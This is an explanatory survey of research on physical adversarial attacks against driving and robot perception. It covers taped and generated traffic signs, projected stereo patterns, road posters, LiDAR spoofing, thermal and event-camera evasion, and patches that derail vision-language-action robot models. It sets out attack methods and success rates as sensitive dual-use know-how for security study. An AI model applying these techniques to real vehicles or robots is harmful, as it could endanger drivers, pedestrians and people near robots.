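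McAfee, a security company, showed that a misread sign could change a car's speed. Its researchers used two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. They first made stickers that fooled a webcam-based classifier, then found that the same stickers made a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They removed stickers one by one until a short strip of black tape was enough. With the cruise control set to adopt the detected limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to work only with the first version of that cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on with a double tap of the lever. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera did not appear susceptible, though McAfee calls its testing of that vehicle very limited.

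Optimisation helped the researchers find the weakness, but the car misread the sign even without an optimised pattern. Anybody could have applied the tape that caused the error, and many people who looked at the sign did not notice it.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

A result on one car does not show whether an attack works on others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list only two earlier studies of printed sign patterns that included a production car. Each used a single car model, which Jia and Lu do not identify, and tried each attack once. The new study used four car models from 2023 and 2024, which the researchers borrowed or rented. It is by largely the same team as SysAdv and was presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

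The researchers focused on hiding attacks and chose the three that had already fooled unknown models with printed signs, which were RP2, Zhao and colleagues' attack, and Jia and Lu's attack. None of the original teams had published code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. On research models, their versions of RP2 and Jia and Lu's attack came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and their version of Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded more often than the original (84.5% against 60.5%). They made each pattern once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, without knowing the cars' own models.

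The tests used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. These five recognition functions, three attacks and two surrogate models gave 30 combinations. The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, at a measured brightness of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car started beyond the distance at which it could detect the sign, about 50 m, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h), the car park's speed limit.

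The researchers counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car did not display the stop symbol before it had passed the sign. They counted an attack on a speed limit sign as successful if the car was not displaying the new limit as it passed, because all three cars with this function show a new limit only once they are halfway past the sign. All cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of three runs.

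| Attack | Surrogate model | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, limit | Car 3, limit | Car 4, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and Lu | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and Lu | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

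Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 failed in every run, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the success rates on unknown models averaged 51.6%, with 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for Zhao and colleagues and 89.8% for Jia and Lu. Jia and Lu's attack nevertheless failed on all four cars, while RP2 succeeded on one. The paper does not name the vulnerable car, by agreement with the manufacturers.

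The 51.6% average comes from counts of video frames on research models, while the 6.67% average counts whole passes in which the sign never appeared on the display. Part of the gap would therefore exist even if the cars ran the same detectors.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. If all three fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, and if all three succeed, it could be as low as 37% (one-sided 95% limits). The researchers explain that three runs of every sign took more than two hours per car, and 30 runs would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely. They think further runs would be unlikely to produce different outcomes.

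The distribution of the results supports them to some extent. If every attack had the same 6.67% chance in every run, six successes in 90 runs would almost certainly be scattered over several combinations. Instead, two combinations account for all six, each succeeding in all three of its runs. Whether a pattern works seems to depend mainly on how it matches the car's particular network, and much less on luck during the drive. An attacker who could test patterns on the right model in advance would therefore have much better odds than 6.67%, while one who picked a pattern and a car at random would probably fail.

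The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, which assumes that every model of a brand has the same system, and the researchers tested only one model each from four of them. The displays also do not show whether a car would have braked or changed its speed.

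### Signs that a car remembers

While trying to explain the many failures, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that most of the cars store a detected sign together with its position. They parked the car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where it had stood. A stored speed limit appeared on the display at that point, while a stored stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot.

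Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run, even when it had been shown for only one second. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after the last detection. The cars could not have got the signs from map data, because the researchers had put them up temporarily on a car-park roof. The paper calls this design spatial memorisation because the car keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, however long that takes.

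Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder, because a single successful detection anywhere on the approach is enough to store the real sign. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason: one false detection is enough to store a sign that does not exist. Wang, Xie and colleagues turn this into two measures, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = Π f_i^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

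Here d is the distance from which the system can detect the unaltered sign. This distance is divided into n bands, and f_i is the attack's success rate per frame in band i. A car at speed v covers vt metres in the time t it needs to store a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to store one during the approach, or d/(nvt) in each band. The products run over all bands.

A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) that can detect a sign from 50 m and needs half a second to store it has ten chances to do so. If a hiding attack has an independent 90% probability of success at each chance, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach in 0.9^10 = 35% of passes. An appearing attack with the same success rate fails only if it fails at all ten chances, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Even an appearing attack with a 10% success rate per chance would put a false sign on the display in 65% of passes.

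Real frames are not independent. If glare or a favourable angle makes the attack succeed once, it will probably succeed again half a second later. In the extreme case, the attack succeeds on all ten chances or on none, and both kinds of attack work in 90% of passes. The true figure for hiding is between 35% and 90% in this example, so SysHA is better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often a car will miss a sign.

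By the same formula, at 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, the car in the example would have about 45 chances to store the sign, and the hiding attack would succeed in 1% of passes. At 35 mph, it would have between six and seven chances, and the attack would succeed in about half of passes. If memory protected the cars in the rooftop tests, the low speed gave them an advantage they would not have on a normal road. The low speed also makes the two successful combinations more impressive, because the patterns must have kept the cars from storing the sign throughout an approach of about 20 seconds.

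But memory cannot be the whole explanation. Car 1 was the only car that did not remember signs, yet all six attacks failed on it. Car 2 remembered both kinds of sign and was the only car the attacks fooled. The paper calls memory one potential major factor. Poor transfer from the surrogate models to the cars' own networks would also explain the failures.

The new measure gives considerably different results for printed stop signs filmed outdoors. The table gives the average share of frames in which each attack hid the sign, followed by SysHA averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. The last two columns are averages over six detectors that the attackers had not used to make the patterns.

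| Attack | Frames, known detector | SysHA, known detector | Frames, unknown detectors | SysHA, unknown detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and Lu | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack fails if it is weak at even one distance, because the car can detect the sign there and store it. Jia and Lu's pattern hid the sign from the detector it was made for in 89% of frames within 5 m but in only 3% between 15 and 20 m, where the car would almost certainly have stored it. Oddly, two of the three attacks score higher on unknown detectors than on the one they were made for, probably because the average includes one or two detectors that the pattern fooled at nearly every distance. That would match the all-or-nothing results on the cars.

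For appearing attacks, the correction goes the other way. The false stop sign of Zhao and colleagues has a SysAA of 87.6% on the known detector and 64.2% on unknown ones, although it looked weaker than their hiding attack when success was counted by frames. Nesting two patterns in one poster, as they did, also helps much less by SysAA. It raised the frame-based success rate by 22 percentage points but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the attack needs only one distance at which it works well.

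The effect of a misclassification attack is harder to predict. If a car reads a sign as 25 mph in some frames and 45 mph in others, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test this.

### A newer test with false signs

If memory makes false signs more likely to succeed, appearing attacks should work well on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two cars from leading brands. Its method, DiffSign, adjusts a text-to-image generator so that the pictures look like advertisements or graffiti to people, but a detector classifies them as traffic signs.

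One car could not detect stop signs, so the researchers mainly tried to produce a false 5 km/h speed limit, along with a false "Children Crossing" sign on another test vehicle. They placed the pictures straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of passes.

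The 97% is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as sign memory predicts. But the two studies used different cars, attacks and signs, so memory may explain only part of the difference. Ma and colleagues describe no passes with an ordinary picture of similar shape and colour, which would have shown how easily these cars report signs in general. The 97% may therefore partly reflect a detector that readily reports anything resembling a sign.

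In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. A further test compared people with a detector. When only the lettering was left out of a generated stop sign, 19% of people still recognised it as a stop sign, while the detector did so in 82% of images. With the shape, colour, lettering and pattern all left out, the rates were 16% and 54%.

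On filmed prints, the false stop sign appeared in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that sign memory would raise the night-time result to 100% for the whole system, but they calculated this figure and ran the car tests by day. They tested the effect on driving only in the CARLA simulator, where the car stopped for the false sign in all ten runs and for none of the older patterns. The older patterns became effective only at short range, too late to influence the car. A single false detection may therefore be enough to put a symbol on the dashboard, but it must also come early to cause an unnecessary stop.

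Other recent sign attacks have not been tested on a car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, printed its altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from various distances and angles to test research models.

### Pranks, natural errors and attacks in the wild

All the events described so far were experiments. When an attack is suspected outside an experiment, the hard part is proving that the alteration caused the error. Cars also misread ordinary signs, for instance when dirt, snow or a low sun obscures them, so an error near a sticker does not prove that the sticker caused it. An investigator would need the vehicle's recordings and, ideally, a repeat drive with the sticker removed.

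Incident lists can overstate the number of attacks on the public because some include research demonstrations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes the Keen Security Lab demonstration, which the researchers staged themselves on a Tesla.

Many ways of misleading a car also use no optimised pattern. A prankster can cover a sign, turn it round or put up a copy of a real one. The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes a study that projected images of people and traffic signs onto roads and flat surfaces to make cars react to them as if they were real. These are ordinary pictures, and a detector that reports a person or a sign has classified them correctly, but the system is wrong to treat a flat image as a solid object. McAfee's strip of tape falls between these methods and optimised attacks, because McAfee deliberately changed what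 the network read, but copying the tape requires no optimisation.

These simple methods make the evidence harder to interpret, because a report that somebody "tricked" a self-driving car could refer to any of them. After making a Tesla accelerate, McAfee described its own work as "highly academic at this time".

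## Depth, LiDAR and combined sensors

A picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road can fool a camera, but a sensor that measures distance should find only flat road there. A car with several kinds of sensor is still not necessarily safe from printed patterns, because each kind responds to a different physical property of the scene, and an attacker can change most of these properties.

| Sensor | What it records | What someone in the scene can change |
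|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | Two pictures from slightly different positions, from which software calculates distance | Surface patterns, projected light |
| LiDAR | Reflected laser pulses, whose travel time gives the distance | Shape and material of objects, false pulses |
| Thermal infrared camera | Heat radiation | Surface temperature, insulation, heat sources |
| Event camera | Changes of brightness at each pixel | Contrast and layout of moving edges |

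### Stripes and stereo distance

A stereo camera takes two pictures at the same moment through lenses a fixed distance apart. A near object shifts further between the two pictures than a distant one, and its distance is

Z = F × B / d

where F is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the shift in pixels, called the disparity. With F = 1,000 and B = 0.3 m, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 30 pixels. To find the disparity, the software compares a small piece of the left picture with pieces along the same row of the right picture and keeps the shift with the lowest matching cost.

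On a regular pattern, several shifts fit. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the matching cost at pixel x, s is the spacing of the repeats in pixels and n is any whole number. If the object at 10 m has stripes that repeat every 10 cm, s is 10 pixels, so disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels fit about equally well. They correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 m. At 5 m, the disparity and the spacing have both doubled, and the candidates are 7.5, 5 and 3.75 m. Driving closer does not resolve the ambiguity by itself.

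Research announced in September 2026 suggests that the problem is widespread. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a team led by Sara Rampazzi found the same weakness in all the sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks it tested. In one test, the researchers projected a chequerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The university's account gives no distances or error rates and leaves open whether the test vehicle braked. Rampazzi notes that the error can also occur without an attacker, for instance when a camera faces a striped fence. The team will present the study at the ACM CCS security conference in November.

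According to the university's account, a small, well-placed pattern is enough. But *DepthVanish* found that repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect on its own, with an estimated distance of 7.1 m against a true distance of 7 m. The two results may be compatible. A patch has edges and sits on a larger surface, and a network can use both to match the repeats correctly. A pattern across much of a car's rear leaves fewer such clues. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises a structure with intervals between the repeated elements.

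*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also found that repetition and gaps were important, along with sharp detail. In its physical test, an unmanned ground vehicle with two cameras approached a pair of patches and stopped 2 m away, recording about 144 stereo image pairs per test. The cameras were 1.8 m above the ground, as on a typical SUV. The vehicle had no LiDAR, so the researchers estimated the correct disparities from the images instead of measuring the distances independently. The test didn't show whether a vehicle steered by the depth estimates would have hit something.

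*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an optimised texture that covers a whole vehicle. The paper's "merging attack" hides the vehicle by making it blend into the background in the depth estimate. The texture was tested in simulation and on real stereo pictures, and the paper reports that it caused a full driving perception system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

### Light instead of print

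The Florida team's projector changed the camera image without anyone attaching a pattern to the vehicle. Gupta and Passerone describe several ways of doing the same to traffic signs. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. Another attack, GhostStripe, uses flickering light-emitting diodes. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the light can be on for some rows and off for others. This puts stripes across the sign in the image, although people see nothing unusual. Retroreflective patches are inconspicuous by day but light up in a car's headlights at night.

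Projected light can also disturb depth estimation from a single camera, making parts of an object vanish from the estimated scene. All these methods depend on the lighting, and a projector in particular has to be bright enough for its pattern to show up in daylight. A visible-light pattern should have little effect on a LiDAR, which measures the return of its own pulses.

### Flat posters that become vehicles

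Many driving systems estimate where objects are from ordinary cameras, without measuring distance. A bird's-eye-view detector converts images from cameras around the car into a map seen from above and places three-dimensional boxes on it to mark objects. It infers distance from appearance, so a flat picture on the road may be enough to make it mark a solid object that isn't there.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that do this while resembling road surface. Their method, AdvRoad, trains a generator to minimise

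L_style + λ J(f(x with poster), y*)

The first term is small when a second network cannot tell the poster from real road. The researchers had used a drone to collect more than 2,000 pictures of real road. J is the detector's training error, calculated as if a vehicle stood where the poster lies (y*). A further step searches the posters the generator can produce for one that works particularly well in a given scene.

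The researchers digitally placed 2 by 4 m posters in 1,000 nuScenes frames, at two positions per frame, 7 to 10 m from the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The table gives the success rates for three detectors that use the same image network.

| Detector | No poster | Picture of a real vehicle | AdvRoad poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
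| BEVDet4D | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

With a different image network, AdvRoad's rates were between 37% and 60%. Against BEVDet4D, an ordinary picture of a vehicle worked almost as well as the optimised poster, so much of that model's weakness has little to do with adversarial optimisation. AdvRoad's contribution is a poster that drivers are less likely to notice. An older, conspicuous poster was more effective, at 91% against BEVDet.

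The researchers made two choices that favoured the attack. They counted every box with a confidence above 0.1, a low threshold that makes false objects easier to create, and they adapted each poster to its scene. Without this adaptation, the success rate against BEVDet was only 23.4%, which is closer to what an attacker could expect from a poster printed without knowledge of the place. An attacker who chose a stretch of road in advance could photograph it and adapt the poster, but could not know the traffic or the light.

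On KITTI, another driving dataset, the attack was strongest at 9 to 10 m. At shorter distances the camera may not capture the whole poster, and at longer distances the poster covers too few pixels.

For the physical test, the researchers built a rig with a camera and a LiDAR and printed a poster on banner fabric. They used the LiDAR only to label training data for a detector suited to this camera, so the test involved no sensor fusion. The false object appeared in 49.4% of 344 trials in sunshine, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. Creasing the poster or covering part of it made less difference, with rates of 40.2% and 43.8% respectively. The paper gives no rate for the same road without a poster.

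These rates are for single-frame detections, and a car would normally wait for several before confirming an object. At 30 km/h, it covers the distance from 10 to 7 m in 0.36 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames per second. If each frame independently had a 49.4% chance of a false detection, a tracker that needs four detections in a row would confirm the false object in about 15% of passes. The true figure is probably higher because neighbouring frames resemble one another, and the poster may also work beyond 10 m. A machine moving at walking pace takes about 43 frames to cover the same three metres, which raises the probability to roughly three quarters.

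Gupta and Passerone describe SABER, an attack that also weakens several bird's-eye-view detectors, using solid adversarial objects placed beside the road near a vehicle instead of on it. The detectors evidently rely on an object's surroundings as well as on the object itself.

### Shaped objects and false laser echoes

LiDAR measures distance directly. The sensor sends out a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates

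Z = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time until the echo returns, which is 67 billionths of a second for an object 10 m away. Many such measurements form a point cloud, in which a detector looks for the shapes of vehicles and people. A poster on the road hardly changes these shapes.

LiDAR points become sparse with distance. A sensor that fires every 0.2° horizontally and every 0.4° vertically places about 85 points on a person at 20 m, but only about 14 at 50 m. With so few points, changing a few can affect whether the detector recognises the person.

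A solid object can mislead a LiDAR detector. Wang, He and colleagues' overview of earlier attacks lists a 2020 study in which Tu and colleagues designed a 3D shape that makes LiDAR detectors miss a vehicle. Gupta and Passerone report the opposite error, in which detection models classified 3D-printed polyhedrons as vehicles. They also describe an object that misled seven 3D models on three datasets, although its designers could see only each model's final output.

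These attacks exploit the learned detector. An odd shape attached to a car does not remove the LiDAR returns from the rest of the car, so software that treated any solid cluster of points above the road as an obstacle might still brake. But it would also brake for harmless things, such as a cloud of spray.

Laser spoofing instead changes the sensor's measurements. The attacker detects the sensor's pulses with a photodiode and fires a laser so that the sensor mistakes the light for an echo. A false echo that arrives 10 nanoseconds after the true one appears 1.5 m further away. The overview by Wang, He and colleagues includes studies that created false objects with injected laser signals and others that made real objects disappear. Disappearance is more serious for pedestrians, because even a simple obstacle rule cannot use missing points.

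Attacking LiDAR is difficult in practice. Wang, He and colleagues note that changing LiDAR data typically requires equipment such as laser diodes or industrial 3D printers, and a spoofer also has to keep the beam on a small sensor that may be moving. Success also depends on the sensor model, so a demonstration on an older sensor is weak evidence that the attack would work on a newer one. For example, if a LiDAR varies the timing of its pulses unpredictably, the attacker doesn't know when to fire.

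### One patch for a visible and a thermal camera

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so ordinary ink has little effect on it. To deceive it, an attacker has to change the pattern of warm and cool areas. Parker (2026), in *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, describes a study presented at NDSS 2026 in which heat sources could hide pedestrians from thermal cameras or make nonexistent obstacles appear.

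In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) looked for a single patch that would fool detectors using either ordinary or thermal cameras. They used aerogel, an insulating material that looks white to an ordinary camera and blocks body heat from a thermal one. Since the material has no printed pattern, they optimised only the patch's outline. Their program moves points around the edge step by step, joins them with a smooth curve, and keeps the outlines that most reduce the detectors' confidence. It needs those scores but not the models' parameters.

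The attack succeeds only if both detectors miss the person:

max(p_visible, p_infrared) < threshold

The program therefore ranks each outline by its progress on the detector it has fooled less. When the researchers instead added the progress on both detectors, the success rate on digital images fell from 73.3% to 50.8%, because some outlines did very well on one detector and failed on the other. The outline matters, since simple shapes such as circles and squares succeeded in only 5.2% of cases on average.

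In the physical test, a person with two aerogel patches stood 4 m from the cameras, and each recording had about 200 frames. The attack succeeded in 73.5% of frames from straight ahead, 67% at 15° to the side and 46.5% at 30°. The success rate was 71% at 6 m, 61.5% when the person sat down and 57% outdoors. In the digital tests, shifting the patches by five pixels reduced the success rate by 18 percentage points, so careless placement would probably weaken the attack.

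The detection threshold was 0.7, which favoured the attack, and no software combined the outputs of the two detectors. The experiment shows that a thermal camera does not provide an independent check if the attacker has planned for it. It did not test a network trained on both kinds of image together.

### Clothing in front of an event camera

An event camera does not take complete pictures at fixed intervals. Each pixel reports an event when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a threshold θ since its last event:

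|log I_now − log I_last| > θ

Each pixel in an event camera records an event when the logarithm of its brightness changes by a threshold, θ. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses θ = 0.2 in its simulation, so a brightness increase of about 22% triggers an event. The camera reacts within microseconds, which is useful in traffic, but a motionless person in front of a motionless camera produces almost no events. When a person moves, events appear mainly where light and dark areas meet. Clothing with black and white blocks adds many such edges inside the body's outline, and an attacker can choose where to place them.

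Lin and colleagues optimised a pattern on a moving 3D figure against RVT, a detector trained on event data recorded in traffic. In simulation, the pattern hid the figure in 63.1% of short sequences, compared with 4.7% for a random pattern. A pattern on the legs alone hid the figure in 21.9% of sequences, compared with 4.7% for one on the upper body alone, perhaps because legs move more when people walk.

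For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on paper and made the sheets into clothing. A fixed event camera recorded people performing the same actions in this outfit and in two sets of ordinary clothes. The table shows the share of sequences in which the detector missed the person.

| Confidence threshold | Ordinary clothes, indoors | Adversarial clothes, indoors | Adversarial clothes, outdoors |
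|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.25 | 0% and 4.3% | 74.3% | 46.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.1 halves the success rate. The indoor comparison is good evidence that the pattern had an effect, but the outdoor test did not include ordinary clothes as a control.

The detector was also poorly suited to these recordings. Without an attack, its average precision for people in ordinary clothes was only 9% to 19%, compared with about 50% for a plain white figure in simulation. The attack might be less effective against a detector that worked properly in the same setting. On a moving car, the background would also produce events, and tests with a fixed camera cannot show how that would change the outcome.

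### When a second sensor helps

Whether an extra sensor protects a machine depends on how the software combines the outputs. Suppose that a pattern hides a pedestrian from the camera in 90% of frames, while the LiDAR misses the pedestrian in 5%. Elsewhere, a poster makes the camera report a false vehicle in 50% of frames, and the LiDAR reports one there in 1%. If the errors of the two sensors are independent, two simple rules give these results:

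| Rule | Real pedestrian missed | False vehicle reported |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 50% |
| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 4.5% | 50.5% |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 90.5% | 0.5% |

A fusion rule that accepts an object when any sensor detects it gives good protection against attacks that hide objects, but none against attacks that create false ones. Requiring all sensors to agree has the opposite effect. A designer who wants to avoid hitting people would choose the first rule and accept some unnecessary braking. Consistency checks between sensors try to improve on both rules by treating disagreement as a warning.

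Many systems weight the sensors' scores instead of applying a fixed rule, so one sensor can override the other. If the camera gives a pedestrian a score of 0.05 and the LiDAR gives 0.70, their plain average is 0.375, which is below a detection threshold of 0.5. With three quarters of the weight on the LiDAR, the combined score is 0.54 and the system still detects the pedestrian. A network that learns its own weights may come to rely on the camera because it is usually informative, and an attacker could exploit that reliance. *Fusion Is Not Enough*, a 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues included in the overview by Wang, He and colleagues, attacked fusion models through the camera alone, using a patch to make them miss objects.

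Agreement between sensors also doesn't prove that an object is where the system places it. A camera's bounding box gives a car's direction but not its distance, so the car could be anywhere in a region that widens with distance, called a frustum. An attacker can add false LiDAR points anywhere in this region, and the two sensors will still be consistent. Gupta and Passerone report that Hallyburton and colleagues evaluated this frustum attack on three LiDAR-only models and five models that combine LiDAR with a camera. The combined models covered three designs, which fuse semantic information, internal features or tracked objects. Fusing the data at a later stage is therefore not an obvious remedy.

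A single solid object can also deceive a camera and a LiDAR together, because its shape determines both the camera image and the laser echoes. The two sensors' errors are then no longer independent. Gupta and Passerone describe a 2021 study by Cao and colleagues that used 3D-printed objects against perception systems with both sensors. Such objects are harder to make and to carry unnoticed than a printed shirt, but they need no electronics or precise timing.

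Researchers have tested attacks on fused systems physically as well as in simulation. Cao and colleagues used printed objects, and others filmed volunteers wearing clothing meant to evade detectors that use visible and thermal cameras. The Florida test used a real vehicle but targeted stereo vision. None of these experiments shows a production vehicle with cameras and LiDAR failing to brake for a person because of a patterned object. A LiDAR that can trigger braking on its own is a serious obstacle to an attacker with only a printed shirt.

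Extra sensors help much less with traffic signs. LiDAR can check whether there is a board beside the road, which exposes a sign projected onto flat ground. But it cannot reliably distinguish a 35 from an 85, because the number is painted on and a strip of tape hardly changes the board's shape.

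## Robots and vehicles whose model goes straight from image to action

When a strip of tape makes a car read a 35 speed limit sign as 85, the wrong number appears somewhere in the car's software, where an engineer could find it. Some newer robots and driving systems produce no such intermediate result. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, and an end-to-end driving planner turns camera images into a path for the car. Neither has to output labelled boxes around objects, so there may be no object label for an attacker to change.

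### From picture and instruction to movement

Many of the robot experiments use OpenVLA, a public VLA model, or versions derived from it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write its calculation as

y = f_act(f_llm([f_prj(f_v(x)), tok(c)]))

The image encoder f_v turns the picture x into features, lists of numbers that describe each part of the picture. The projector f_prj converts these into the format that the language model uses for words, and tok(c) does the same for the instruction c, such as "put the bottle into the pot". The language model f_llm processes both together, and the action head f_act converts the result into a command y. For a typical arm, y is seven numbers that specify how to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. The robot carries out the command, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

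The model never produces a box or confidence score for the bottle. The nearest equivalent is its attention, a set of weights for how strongly each word draws on each part of the picture. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) plotted these weights for the nouns in an instruction. The weights normally peaked on the right object, but with an adversarial patch in view, the peaks moved to the background or to areas beside the patch. The researchers treat this shift as a useful indicator, not as proof of why the robot fails.

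Since the output is a movement, most of these studies count failed tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten table-top tasks each. But robots also fail without an attack. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of LIBERO runs with no patch in view. Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 81.0% on the same benchmark, which counts every failed run. If their copies of the model were equally reliable without a patch, the patch accounts for about 57 percentage points of that rate.

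### Disturbing features or steering the action

A feature-level attack pushes the network's internal state away from what it would be without the patch. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, do this in the last layer before the action output, and tried two measures of distance:

D_R = ‖H_p − H_c‖ / ‖H_c‖

D_C = 1 − (H_p · H_c) / (‖H_p‖ ‖H_c‖)

H_c is the model's internal state for the clean picture, and H_p is its state for the same picture with the patch. D_R increases with any change in the state, while D_C increases only if the state's direction changes. For example, doubling every number in the state gives a D_R of 1 but a D_C of 0. Neither measure requires the attacker to choose a wrong movement, so a single patch can be optimised on many tasks that call for different movements.

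Lu and colleagues offer an argument for why such a pattern should also work on a model the attacker has never seen. They assume that the features of the target model are roughly a linear function of those of the surrogate,

f_target(x) = f_surrogate(x) A + e(x)

where A is a fixed matrix and e(x) a remainder. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δz, the target's features must then shift by at least

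‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δz‖ − ε

where ε limits how much the remainder can change and σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can shrink a vector. A large enough shift in the surrogate therefore guarantees a shift in the target, provided that σ_min(A) isn't close to zero. In their data, a linear map explained about 65% of the variance in the target's features, and the strongest correlations between the two models were nearly perfect. Neither finding shows how large σ_min(A) is, because it depends on the directions in which the models agree least. The inequality makes transfer plausible, but it doesn't predict how much a robot's movements will change.

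An action-level attack works on the output. Han and colleagues choose a target command a*, for example one that keeps the arm still, and look for a patch P that minimises

L(P) = mean over images of Σ w_i (a_i(P) − a_i*)²

where a_i(P) is the i-th number in the robot's command with the patch in view and w_i is its weight. They search with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, starting from an ordinary picture so that the patch keeps a natural look. One version of the attack needs the model's parameters. Another needs only its commands: the program tries many small variations, compares the robot's responses and moves towards the variations that worked best. At the default setting this takes more than 200,000 queries per patch. Somebody with a copy of the model can run them, but a passer-by who meets the robot on the pavement cannot.

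Wang and colleagues' patch works on both levels. It shifts the model's attention on the instruction's nouns and turns the gripper in a direction that would bend its path sharply, on the assumption that good arm movements are smooth. They use only the first images of a task, since a real attacker is unlikely to have a recording of the whole run in advance. OpenVLA failed in 58.7% of runs on average when they used the first 10 images, and in 81.0% when they used the first 30. The longest run in each of the four suites lasts between 220 and 520 steps.

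This restriction is more realistic than those in earlier attacks, but the attack still takes time to prepare. The optimisation took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, and the attacker must then print and place the patch. The attack would be most practical against a robot that repeats the same job all day.

### Known and unknown models

Lu and colleagues compared their feature-level patch with older patches that target the action. The table shows the share of tasks the robot completed in simulation. Both kinds of patch were optimised with an OpenVLA model trained on recordings of real robots, which is why the paper labels these results "physical" although the tests were run in simulation.

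| Model under attack | No patch | Action-level patch | Feature-level patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, same design as the surrogate | 76.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w, retrained on all four suites | 98.3% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-oft, retrained separately for each suite | 97.0% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0, a different design | 92.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

The action-level patch was slightly stronger on the familiar design and clearly weaker on the retrained ones. Lu and colleagues noticed that it had come to resemble the robot's gripper, which suggests that the optimisation had specialised in one robot's appearance. Removing the feature-level objective from their own method raised the completion rate from 61.5% to 85.8%. Removing any one of the other parts, including the terms that draw attention to the patch and change its apparent meaning, raised it by two percentage points or less, which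 chance could explain over 400 runs.

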